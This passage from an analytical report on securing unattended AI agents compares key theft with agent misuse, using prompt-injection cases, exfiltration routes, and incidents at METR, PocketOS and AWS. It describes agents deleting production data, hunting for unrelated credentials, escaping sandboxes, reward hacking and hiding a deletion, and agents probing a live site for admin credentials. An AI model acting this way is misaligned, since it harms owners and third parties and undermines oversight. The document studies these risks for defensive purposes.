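Meta meant the rule to last only until models could resist prompt injection reliably, and Anthropic now claims to be close. Willison's posts tagged *lethal-trifecta* (2026) describe an evaluation of Claude Code's auto mode, in which software rather than the user decides whether to allow the agent's actions. Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to try 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three of Anthropic's recent models.

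This good result suggests that attacks that worked easily in 2025 would often fail today. But earlier defences also looked good until attackers adapted to them. In 2025, researchers including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. According to Willison, they got past most of these defences more than 90% of the time by adjusting their attacks to each one. A zero in Anthropic's evaluation is therefore weaker evidence of resistance to a determined attacker than of resistance to the attacks in its 72 scenarios.

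Willison also describes an attack that might not look suspicious to any model. A software project's instructions tell the agent to run a helper program before the tests, as many legitimate projects do, and the helper steals data. Egress control could stop this theft even if the agent noticed nothing wrong, because the helper would still have to send the data somewhere. Willison says the strength of recent models makes him keener to keep harmful tools and data away from agents, since those models are also good at finding ways through firewalls.

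Our engineer can also check a limit more easily than she can check a model. She can try to reach a blocked address from the sandbox and see the request fail. She would have to rely on tests like Anthropic's to find out how her model would respond to every possible email, and the answer could change with the next model.

### Leaks through permitted routes

Egress control fails if an attacker can receive data at a permitted destination. Willison has collected several cases in which security researchers demonstrated this in commercial products.

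| Product | What the product permitted | How the data could get out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Cowork (Anthropic) | Requests to Anthropic's own API | The agent uploads files with the attacker's API key, so they arrive in the attacker's account |
| Antigravity (Google) | Visits to a site where anyone can log web requests | The agent puts stolen credentials in a web address on that site |
| Agentforce (Salesforce) | Images from a domain whose registration had expired | The researchers registered the domain and received customer data in requests for images |
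| Copilot Cowork (Microsoft) | Emails to the user's own inbox | Images in the email send data to an outside site when the user opens it |

GitHub Agentic Workflows has had the same problem. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) reports that Noma Security got an agent to copy content from a private repository into a public comment. The workflow allowed the agent to post comments, so both the destination and the kind of write were permitted. According to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, the researchers say the flaw has no code fix.

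It may well be impossible to guarantee that a model will ignore a malicious issue, but the owner could have prevented this leak by limiting the agent's access. The agent could read the organization's other repositories, public and private. According to GitHub's *Using at Scale in Organizations*, a workflow needs explicit extra authentication to read a repository other than its own, so someone must have added that access. Without it, the agent couldn't have copied anything from the private repository, whatever instructions the issue contained.

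An agent that publishes its output should read only what the owner is willing to publish. If the agent needs private data, a list of allowed domains is often as coarse as a broker's list of hosts, so the proxy should also control which account the agent uses. In the Claude Cowork case, a proxy that replaced the attacker's key with the owner's would have sent the files to the owner's account, where the attacker couldn't retrieve them.

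### Harmful changes that look normal

Staged writes have a different weakness. Suppose an agent maintains the code of an online shop, and an injected instruction leads it to propose raising the largest automatic refund from $50 to $5,000. The proposal is one small code change with no links or secrets, so it would pass every fixed check. The AI reviewer might notice, but GitHub uses the same AI engine for the review as for the task, with different instructions. What misled the agent might also mislead the reviewer, especially if the agent has repeated the attacker's explanation in its proposal.

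Hartman proposes a broker that compares each action an agent requests with the agent's task and usual behaviour before issuing a credential for that action. The credential might last only 60 seconds. Routine actions would go ahead automatically, while risky ones would need a person's approval. The proposal is an early draft of a standard, and it would probably work poorly in the refund example too, because an agent that edits the shop's code every night would be behaving as usual.

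The owner can choose which changes to allow an agent to make according to how bad an undetected mistake would be. An agent that proposes code for a person to review can do much less harm than one that publishes it. A false bug report might waste an hour of a developer's time, but that is tolerable, and the developer can close the issue afterwards. If an agent issues refunds itself, ordinary code should compare each one with the payment record and refuse any that exceeds what the customer paid. That check would work whatever the agent had read, because the agent can't edit the record.

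### Tasks that don't fit

Strict limits can make an agent too weak to be worth running. In June 2026, OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, which restricts ChatGPT's outgoing network requests so that an injected instruction can't easily make it send data to an attacker. According to Willison, OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, said the mode was "not meant for everyone" because it makes the product less useful.

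Staging also prevents an agent from seeing the effects of its changes. An agent in GitHub's sandbox can run tests on a copy of the code, but it can't publish a new version, watch how it performs and fix it during the same run. An agent needs that ability to repair a failing website overnight.

Other jobs lose very little from staged writes. GitHub describes a ten-person team, Aspire, that had been falling behind on documentation and now uses Agentic Workflows to propose documentation based on finished product changes. Subject experts then review it. This is a single case, published by the tool's maker, and it suits staged writes unusually well because an expert would want to read the documentation before publication anyway.

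A limit can also show that part of a job never needed an agent. In the 02:00 job, fetching the day's emails and posting a summary to Slack take the same steps every night, so ordinary code could do both. The model is useful for understanding customers' complaints, which doesn't require a shell or a database login. The overnight website repair can't be divided so easily. Its owner would have to either accept the risk that an attacker who misleads the agent could change the live site, or leave the repair until somebody is awake.

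## Is theft of the key or misuse by the agent the greater danger?

To steal a key, an attacker copies it and uses it from somewhere else. Misuse happens when the agent itself does harm with a key, because somebody has tricked it or it has made a mistake. The remedies differ. A credential broker would prevent most theft of our engineer's keys, but not their misuse. Staged writes limit misuse, but if the agent's environment still contains a token that can write to every repository, a thief who copies the token can skip the staging.

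The engineer could start by hiding her keys if theft caused most of the damage, but that would be a poor first step if misuse did. Several organizations have described cases in enough detail to compare the two.

### METR's stolen key

METR (2026) gives the fullest account of a theft, in which an attacker stole one of its own API keys that March. A METR researcher was running agents on a personal server rented from Amazon and controlled them through a web application, which the researcher had deliberately put on the internet behind a Google login. An AI had written the application's code, and a flaw in it let everyone in when the login check stopped working. The check failed silently, and the server was open to the public for several days.

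The server held a key for METR's account for publicly available models. An attacker found the application and asked an agent for the key, and the agent disclosed it. The attacker also set up a way to log in to the server later. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to spend about $600,000 in credits, although METR lost no cash because the model's developer had given it the credits.

METR's staff didn't notice partly because they often run very large evaluations, which produce heavy usage and many odd errors. They had learned to ignore rate limit warnings, since many were false. Not all users of METR's usage dashboard could see the requests the provider had refused for exceeding those limits. METR also wasn't paying, so no budget would run out, and the provider had no way to set a spending limit on this kind of key.

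If the attacker spent at a steady rate, the theft cost about $29,000 a day. An alert that someone acted on within two days would have prevented about 90% of the loss.

The key's scope limited the damage. METR keeps its credentials for unreleased models, and for models without their usual safeguards, behind separate barriers, and this researcher had no access to them. METR and its security consultant, Calif, found that the attacker had compromised only the one key.

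METR traced the usage to the server, shut the server down, replaced every credential on it, revoked the researcher's access and wiped the researcher's laptop. It tightened its rules about putting its credentials on personal machines and now reviews applications before researchers publish them. It also added spending alerts where providers allow them, shortened the lifetimes of some credentials and reduced some permissions.

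A broker on another machine would have kept the agent from disclosing the key. But the attacker could log in to the server, so they could probably have kept sending requests through the broker until METR noticed. The broker's records would have shown that all these requests came from one researcher's server, which might have helped METR find the source sooner.

The agent made this theft easy, but the theft may have been possible without it. An attacker who can log in to a server can often read the keys stored there, so the key might also have been stolen from a conventional program with the same broken login.

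### Keys within reach of agents on GitHub

METR's attacker needed a broken login to reach an agent. Agents in GitHub Actions can be easier to reach, because many read issues and comments that anyone with a GitHub account can write.

Aikido, a company that sells code-scanning software, looked for agents that read such text while they had access to powerful credentials. Daelman reports in *PromptPwnd* that the weakness affected at least five Fortune 500 companies. It also affected Google's repository for its coding agent, Gemini CLI, where an agent sorted incoming issues. That agent could reach a key for Google's models, a Google Cloud access token and a GitHub token that could change issues and pull requests. Working on a private copy with test credentials, Aikido got the agent to publish the model key and the GitHub token in an issue. Google fixed the problem within four days of Aikido's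 report.

Aikido had confirmed a working attack on only some of the workflows it found, and some attacks required a project collaborator's permissions. Default settings also protect many users, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's GitHub Actions normally run only when someone who can already write to the repository triggers them. Owners can turn this check off, for instance to let the agent answer strangers' bug reports. When Aikido tested Anthropic's agent with the check off, an outsider could almost always obtain a powerful GitHub token. An owner would have to weaken a second setting to expose OpenAI's agent in the same way.

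In April 2026, security engineer Aonan Guan and researchers at Johns Hopkins University published similar findings about three other products. The table combines the accounts in SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* and The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*.

| Agent | What starts a run | What an outsider could obtain | The vendor's response |
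| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | A proposed code change | The Anthropic API key, GitHub tokens and other secrets in the run | Rated the flaw critical, blocked one tool, expanded its security documentation and paid $100 |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | An issue or comment | The Gemini API key | Added protective instructions to the prompt and paid $1,337 |
| GitHub's Copilot agent | A person assigning it an issue | Secrets in the run, despite GitHub's filter and firewall | Called the problem a known limitation of the design and paid $500 |

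Guan told SecurityWeek that these fixes left the main problem in place. Google's agent still had the same tools, and Anthropic had blocked one tool instead of allowing only those that a security review needs. He had not tried to fully bypass Anthropic's fix, so his view that the attack would still work is an informed guess.

None of the three vendors published a security advisory or assigned a CVE, the public identifier that security software uses to recognize a known flaw. The Next Web points out that people who kept using an older version might never learn that it was vulnerable. By August, according to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*, researchers had found further critical flaws in agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. All three companies released fixes or other protections, and this time Anthropic assigned a CVE.

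In *Comment and Control*, Fendley, Liu and colleagues (2026), including Guan, collected 112,568 workflows from 55,684 active GitHub repositories and identified 4,174 whose agents an outsider could hijack. That is about 3.7% of the workflows, but many presumably contain no agent, so the share of agent workflows at risk must be higher. The most common result of a hijack was a leaked credential. The researchers ran their tests on private copies with made-up secrets, then reported the flaws to the vendors.

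*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) found a weakness in Google's example of a workflow that sorts issues on a schedule. A stranger's issue could influence the model's output, and later steps used that output with more privileges than the stranger had. Hiding the key from the model might not have helped, because ordinary code did the privileged work. One of GitHub's official templates had a related problem, and GitHub changed it in late February 2026. Developers copy examples like these into their own projects, and the copies don't change when the original does.

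These findings all come from tests, so they show what an attacker could have done. They may also overstate how typical theft is. A leaked key is convenient proof that an attack worked, because researchers can compare the published text with the real secret. But an attacker who can make an agent publish its GitHub token may also be able to make it use the token, so the researchers could have counted the same flaw as misuse.

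### What attackers have tried to get

*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) provides a little evidence about what real attackers want. It examined hidden text on GitHub that people had addressed to AI agents. Attacks were rare, and their most common goal was to steal credentials from the agent's environment. Of 43 targets, 19 were repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic, which were early and public users of agents for sorting issues and reviewing code.

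Some people wanted the agent to do something for them instead. One account tried to make agents promote its repositories, and another project contained an instruction for visitors' agents to buy a digital currency.

Theft is probably the easier goal for an attacker who knows little about the target. Most agents have some key, and the attacker can find out later what it opens. To make an agent issue a refund, an attacker would first have to know that it can. The ARTEX operators, for example, collected keys in bulk and sorted them afterwards.

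This is the best available evidence that deliberate attackers prefer theft, but it covers only hidden text on one website. It can't show how often attackers email instructions to a support inbox like our engineer's, and it excludes harm an agent causes by mistake.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, a coding agent deleted the company's production database without any attacker being involved.

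In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane gives his company's side. He says the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where the company tests changes. When it hit a credential mismatch, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. Nobody had given it a token for this, so it used one it found in a file unrelated to its task. The deleted volume held production data, and the backups on it disappeared too.

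The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars that the rental companies had no record of. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

The agent's instructions prohibited destructive actions that nobody had requested. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken. He calls this a confession, but the model generated it after the deletion, so it is weak evidence of what led the agent to act. The written rules did, however, fail to prevent the deletion.

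*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway employee Abdelwahab, gives the company's account. Railway's API carried out the deletion because the token was valid, as it would have for any script. Users who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. Railway recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reports. The company has since applied the 48-hour delay to API deletions and also delayed the deletion of backups.

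Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Crane says Railway's tokens can't be restricted by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab says they can be restricted to one workspace, project or environment, and that this token covered the whole account. He concedes that Railway's token page didn't make the choice clear.

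Railway's account contradicts Crane's on environments and projects, but it doesn't fully answer his complaint. A token limited to staging should not have been able to delete production data. But if PocketOS needed to manage the domains of its live services, it would have needed a production token, and none of the project tokens Abdelwahab describes is limited to domain changes. So even the narrowest suitable token might have been able to delete the volume.

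This case has elements of both theft and misuse. The agent took a key that was meant for another purpose, as a thief would, and then did the damage itself. A broker for the agent's own keys would not have helped while the agent could still read this file. Our engineer's agent could do the same if it runs under her account, whatever she puts in its environment variables.

### The AWS outage

A December 2025 outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, also seems to have involved an agent with too much access. It interrupted Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, for about 13 hours in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China.

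The *Financial Times* attributed the outage to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the newspaper relied on four unnamed people, and AWS never made its internal report public. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (2026) summarizes their account. Kiro deleted and recreated the environment it was working on. It normally needs two people to approve a change, but it had the permissions of the engineer operating it, which human error had made broader than expected.

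Amazon disputes this explanation and blames "misconfigured access controls". It says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action, and that no customers contacted it about the interruption. Neowin's *Internal AI bot caused AWS outages, Amazon says its employees' fault* quotes a company statement that an engineer used a role with broader permissions than expected. (In AWS, a role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on.) Amazon also denies the newspaper's claim that a second event affected AWS. It now requires a colleague's review before anyone gets access to production.

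In both accounts, the role was too broad. They differ on whether the agent was to blame, and outsiders can't settle that without the internal report. The disagreement matters less for choosing a remedy, because a narrower role would have stopped Kiro, a faulty script or a tired engineer from making the same change.

There is no sign that anyone stole a credential. AWS roles normally use temporary credentials, so a short lifetime probably gave no protection either.

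Agents can also misuse other people's credentials. OpenAI's report on the July 2026 Hugging Face incident describes agents using third parties' publicly exposed credentials.

### Which remedies would have helped

The table compares these cases with the four remedies. "J" marks a judgement. Entries without it follow from what the companies reported.

| Case | Key hidden from the agent | Narrow key | Short-lived key | Limited actions |
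| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR: stolen model key | Reduces the harm, though the attacker could still use the key through the server (J) | Kept the loss to public models; a spending cap would have reduced it further (J) | Helps little while the attacker can get new keys from the server (J) | Helps little (J) |
| Agents on GitHub: leaks in tests | Prevents the agent from leaking the key, but not from misusing it (J) | Reduces what a thief or the agent can do (J) | Reduces the time a leaked key works (J) | Reduces leaks and misuse if software checks the agent's output (J) |
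| PocketOS: deleted database | Prevents the deletion if the agent can't read the file and no broker adds the token (J) | Prevents it if the token covers only staging or only domains (J) | Prevents it if the token expired after the domain work (J) | A 48-hour delay makes the deletion reversible |
| AWS: interrupted service | No effect (J) | Prevents the outage, on Amazon's account of the cause | No effect (J) | Probably prevents it if a second person must approve the change (J) |

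A narrower key would have helped in every row, whether or not there was an attacker. Hiding the key helps most against an outsider who wants to copy it, but it doesn't help in a case like Amazon's, where the agent was already using its operator's permissions. This is some evidence for narrowing keys first. But four rows are too few to rank the remedies with much confidence, and the GitHub row combines several tests in which nobody was harmed.

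The table also overstates the benefit of narrow keys, because services don't always offer a suitable one. METR and PocketOS both ran into limits on what their providers offered. An owner in that position can't narrow the key any further and has to rely on a measure from another column.

For our engineer, the greater danger depends on the credential. Theft is the greater danger for her model key, because a thief can spend money with it from anywhere, up to the key's spending cap. For the database password, misuse by the agent is the greater danger, because a thief would first have to get into the company's network, where the agent already runs.

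The GitHub token is dangerous both if it is stolen and if the agent misuses it. Narrowing its access would reduce both risks and take much less time than building a broker.

### How the runs started

None of the cases of real harm involved an agent known to have started on a timer. The PocketOS agent was an interactive coding tool. The AWS case also appears interactive, since an engineer was operating Kiro, although the public accounts don't describe the session. METR's attacker interacted with the agent directly, and METR doesn't say whether the researcher had scheduled any of the agents' work.

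Most of the agents the researchers tested on GitHub started automatically after an event, such as someone opening an issue. Copilot was an exception because a person had to assign the issue to it. Google's example workflow for sorting issues was the clearest scheduled case, but the researchers found a weakness in it without identifying any victims.

This is poor evidence that scheduled agents are safer, because there may be far fewer of them than interactive ones, and news reports often leave out how a run began. The event-triggered tests are probably the closest match to the 02:00 job, because those agents also read strangers' text and act without waiting for a person.

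### Why published cases can't settle the proportions

Some harms are much easier to notice than others. PocketOS learned of its deletion almost immediately because its product stopped working, but the thief in the METR case spent about $600,000 over three weeks before anyone recognized the theft. A thief who used $20 a week might never have been noticed. Misuse by the agent can also be hard to notice. If a stranger's email leads an agent to close a genuine bug report, the tracker shows an ordinary change by an authorized account.

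Differences in detection can make the less common problem look like the more common one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 key thefts and 200 harmful mistakes by agents occur in a year. If owners discover and publish 5% of the thefts and 50% of the mistakes, the public sees 50 thefts and 100 mistakes. Mistakes would look twice as common as thefts, although thefts were five times as common.

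Companies also choose what to publish. METR wrote a detailed report even though it had lost no cash, while Amazon commented on its outage only after a newspaper reported it. Public collections of incidents can't fully correct for this, because they depend on what reaches the public. *Incident 1442*, the AI Incident Database's entry on the AWS outage, qualifies Kiro's role with "reportedly" and includes Amazon's denial. That is a fair way to record a disputed case, but anyone counting the entries would still have to decide whether to classify it as misuse by an agent or a person's mistake.

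Some incidents are hard to classify as theft or misuse even when the facts are clear. The PocketOS agent took a token and then misused it. In the case NordLayer found, a coding assistant sent passwords to its model provider with no attacker involved, so the passwords leaked but perhaps nobody stole them. The confused deputy, Tymshare's compiler, would count as misuse by the program or as an attack by the customer, depending on whether the customer knew what would happen.

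Better incident reports would separate theft of the key from misuse by the agent. For each case, a company could say what started the run, whether the key left the agent's environment, whether the harm came from the agent's own requests or someone else's, and how much was lost to theft and to misuse. METR's loss would count entirely as theft and PocketOS's entirely as misuse, while a case in which an attacker misled an agent and then used its key would count partly as both. Reports should also include accidents that the owner reversed in time, since a deletion reveals the same weakness whether it disrupts work for an hour or a weekend.

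Even complete reports would not let us calculate a rate, because nobody publishes the number of agents that ran without trouble. Hosting companies could supply much of the missing data. They know how many scheduled, event-triggered and interactive runs they host, and with customers' permission they could check a random sample of each for leaked keys and harmful actions. The sample would have to be large if serious harm is rare, but it would include runs whose owners had noticed nothing wrong, which none of the cases described here do.

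## What changes when nobody watches the run

If our engineer started her agent by hand every afternoon, with the same inbox and the same four keys, the keys would be just as broad and the agent could read them just as easily. The only difference would be that she was there to watch, so the risk the timer adds depends on how much harm she would have prevented.

Someone watching the run can refuse a command before it executes, notice that something looks wrong, or stop the agent partway through, though people are fairly bad at all three.

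### How carefully people approve commands

Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file change and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that with this setting "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". A cron job runs with nobody there to answer, so an approval prompt stops the work. The quickest fix is to start the agent with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, which turns the prompts off.

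Many people turn off permission prompts even when they are at the keyboard. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 25% of interactive sessions start with them off, and users approve 97% of the prompts they do see. That approval rate by itself is little evidence of careless review, because most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve nearly all of them too.

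Anthropic commissioned an experiment in which a research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the prompts with auto mode's automatic checks, so it had an interest in a poor human score. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, and someone watching her own production database would probably do better. The decline over a session is harder to attribute to either factor. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, including all but six of those the testers refused.

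An approval prompt also doesn't help if an attacker starts the agent. Docker describes malicious versions of Nx, a popular build tool, that attackers published in August 2025. The malware looked for coding agents installed on the victim's machine, started them with approval prompts turned off, and had them search for files likely to contain secrets.

### Noticing and stopping in time

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that users tend to see only an agent's final reply, so an attack can do harm and leave the reply looking normal. They studied a public competition in which attackers tried to do both. Dziemian (2026) reports in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and no model resisted them all.

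If instructions in an email led our engineer's agent to send customers' messages to a stranger, the agent could still post its usual summary to Slack. The summary would be the same whether she was at her desk or asleep. She would have to follow the individual commands to see the unfamiliar web address receiving the messages.

A person watching the run might be too slow to stop the agent. The PocketOS agent deleted the company's database in nine seconds, which is barely long enough to read a command and understand it. A person can do more about harm that builds up, as when an agent closes one issue after another or emails every customer in turn.

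### A year of nightly runs

Suppose the agent meets one attack every night, and each attack independently succeeds with probability p. The chance of at least one success in a year is 1 − (1 − p)^365, which is about 31% if p is 0.1% and 97% if p is 1%. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker and describes it as a meaningful risk.

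The same formula can roughly estimate how much a watcher helps. If a person refused 13.6% of the harmful commands, as the testers did, p would fall from 0.1% to 0.0864%. The table compares this with a check that blocks 89% of them, as auto mode did.

| Chance that one attack succeeds | Nobody checks | A person refuses 13.6% | Software blocks 89% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 31% a year | 27% a year | 4% a year |
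| 1% | 97% a year | 96% a year | 33% a year |

On these numbers, watching the agent every night for a year would reduce the engineer's risk by about four percentage points at most. The software would reduce it much more, without anyone watching. Both columns are probably optimistic, because the commands in the experiment were obviously dangerous and an attacker would try to disguise theirs. But they suggest that running the agent on a schedule mainly removes human supervision, which was already a weak safeguard.

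Few real jobs face an attack every night. If our engineer's inbox received one a month, the chance of at least one successful attack in a year would be about 1% for p = 0.1% and 11% for p = 1%. If it received ten a night, the chance would be 97% even for p = 0.1%. The number of attacks matters more than the number of runs. An agent that reads each email once would face the same attacks if she ran it weekly instead of nightly. But a scheduled agent that rereads the same web page every night gives a single malicious page 365 chances a year to work.

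The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but measurements show they aren't. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives a success rate of 4.7% for one strong attack, 33.6% for ten attempts and 63% for a hundred. If attempts were independent, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. Some tasks are probably much easier to attack than others, so repeated attempts keep succeeding on those and failing on the rest. If half of all jobs had a p of 0.2% and the other half were immune, the average p would be 0.1%, but the average chance of at least one success over a year would be 26% instead of 31%.

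That should reassure the owner of a strong job, but not our engineer, who doesn't know whether hers is strong. If her issue tracker were public, an attacker could also check each morning whether last night's email had worked and, if it hadn't, send a better one.

### Current injection rates

Developers publish prompt injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results for Claude Opus 5, released in July, on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models. VentureBeat covered the February card for Claude Opus 4.6 and the May card for Opus 4.8.

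The newest independent results come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports some of the tracker's injection figures.

| Model and setting | Attempts allowed | Success rate | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 0.2% | Schneier on Security |
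| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.0% | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 20.0% | Schneier on Security |
| Gemini 4 Argon, Gray Swan tracker | 15 | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, Gray Swan tracker | 15 | 94.3% | iAfrica |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser, safeguards on | 1 | 0.5% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser, safeguards off | 1 | 31.5% | VentureBeat |
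| Claude Opus 4.6 writing code, no extra safeguards | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, safeguards on | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |

The July and December figures may not be strictly comparable, since Gray Swan has revised its benchmark. OpenAI instead reports a robustness score. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's October figure for that model, which implies that about 2.9% of the attacks got through.

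The choice of model and the way the agent works both greatly affect the risk. Our engineer's agent handles text and shell commands, so its risk is probably closer to the coding agent's than to that of an agent clicking through a graphical interface. But the coding test didn't include an inbox of strangers' mail, so she can't assume its zero result applies to her agent.

### Will better models be enough?

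Models are improving rapidly, which gives some reason to expect them to solve the problem. On the same benchmark, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, about two months later. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) says the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used tests. Our engineer could get much of this improvement by changing one line in her script.

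Even if every attack fails in a test, the risk over a year can be fairly high. In the evaluation that Anthropic commissioned for auto mode, all 720 attack attempts failed. By a standard statistical rule, even if the attempts had been independent, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.4%. At that rate, nightly attacks would have a more than 75% chance of succeeding at least once in a year. The attempts weren't independent, because they repeated 72 scenarios ten times each, so the test rules out even less.

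The test also used attacks that its designers had optimized against an older model. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for auto mode and succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of tries.

Researchers at the University of Waterloo and two other universities found a similar gap when they trained small models to resist injection. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026), standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time, but attackers who rewrote their text over about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks that the researchers had chosen as weak spots. They also found that training on a larger collection of attacks often gave a weaker defence, apparently because many of the attacks were rewordings of the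 same trick. A developer's claim to have trained on thousands of attacks may therefore be poor evidence that a model resists injection.

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* claims successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon, which did nearly as well as Argon on Gray Swan's tracker. PromptArmor works in AI security, so it has something to gain from that result.

A better model makes attacks succeed less often, and a limit outside the model reduces the damage when one does succeed. When the possible loss is small, the model alone can be enough. A 31% chance of losing one month's $20 model budget is an expected loss of about $6, which doesn't justify spending a day building a sandbox. But even a 1% yearly chance of losing a production database is hard to accept if two PostgreSQL commands would remove that risk.

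### Agents that overstep without an attacker

Resistance to injection doesn't help when the agent exceeds its authority on its own. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several incidents from the company's internal log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of a code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a production database. Anthropic attributes these incidents to overeagerness, meaning that the agent tries to help but goes further than the user would have allowed.

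In another example from the log, similar to the 02:00 job, an agent hit a login error and, without asking, began searching environment variables and configuration files for other keys that might work. If our engineer's GitHub token expired one night, her agent could do the same, and it would find the database password on its first try.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes Anthropic's tests of its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a weakened sandbox. An agent could solve most of them only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2, released in November, in 3.1%. The rate should be lower for ordinary jobs because most of these scenarios required escape. However, Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion more often than earlier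 models that it was being tested, and it might behave differently when it doesn't suspect a test.

Rates of reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the letter of a task while defeating its purpose or crossing a boundary, vary widely among other developers' models. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reports that Gray Swan's test found rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. If this had happened at 02:00, the other team would not have found out until morning.

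AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* describes an October 2026 experiment by Trajectory Labs, the company that ran the injection test for Anthropic. Trajectory Labs asked agents for the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist and told them repeatedly never to stop. About 40 agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, for administrators' credentials. After the researchers moved the experiment to a local copy of the site, some agents found the real server's address and reconnected. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI couldn't confirm this.

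Nobody is there to answer questions during a nightly job, so many people might write "don't ask questions, just finish" in its instructions, even though few would write "never give up". Our engineer should tell her agent to stop and report when it is blocked. This removes one reason for the agent to look for a way around the block, though it doesn't contain the agent.

When Anthropic tested an early version of auto mode on 52 real overeager actions, it missed 17%, or about nine. Usually it had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had approved. That mistake could be more likely in a scheduled job, where the only evidence of consent is an instruction someone wrote months ago. After blocking three actions in a row or twenty in total, auto mode normally prompts the user for a decision, but in an unattended run it ends the process. That is the right way for this job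 to fail, because the engineer loses only one night's summary.

### Noticing a bad run

The schedule should make unusual behaviour easier to spot. A developer's use of an agent varies from hour to hour, but the 02:00 job does almost the same thing every night. Our engineer could record a month of normal runs, noting how many model calls the agent makes, how many issues it opens, which hosts it contacts and how long it takes. If it normally makes 40 calls and one night makes 900, she should investigate.

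The time of day is an even better signal, provided each job has its own keys. Her job finishes before 02:30, so its keys should be idle for more than 23 hours a day. If the model provider's records show calls at three in the afternoon, someone else probably has the key. She has to check the provider's records because a thief using a copied key leaves no trace on her server.

A hard spending cap works while everyone is asleep, whereas an alert at the same amount only sends a message. The cap also protects better when it is close to the job's normal cost. If the job costs $1 a night, a $50 monthly cap leaves room for busy nights, but a $1,000 cap would let a thief spend as much as the job normally does in nearly three years.

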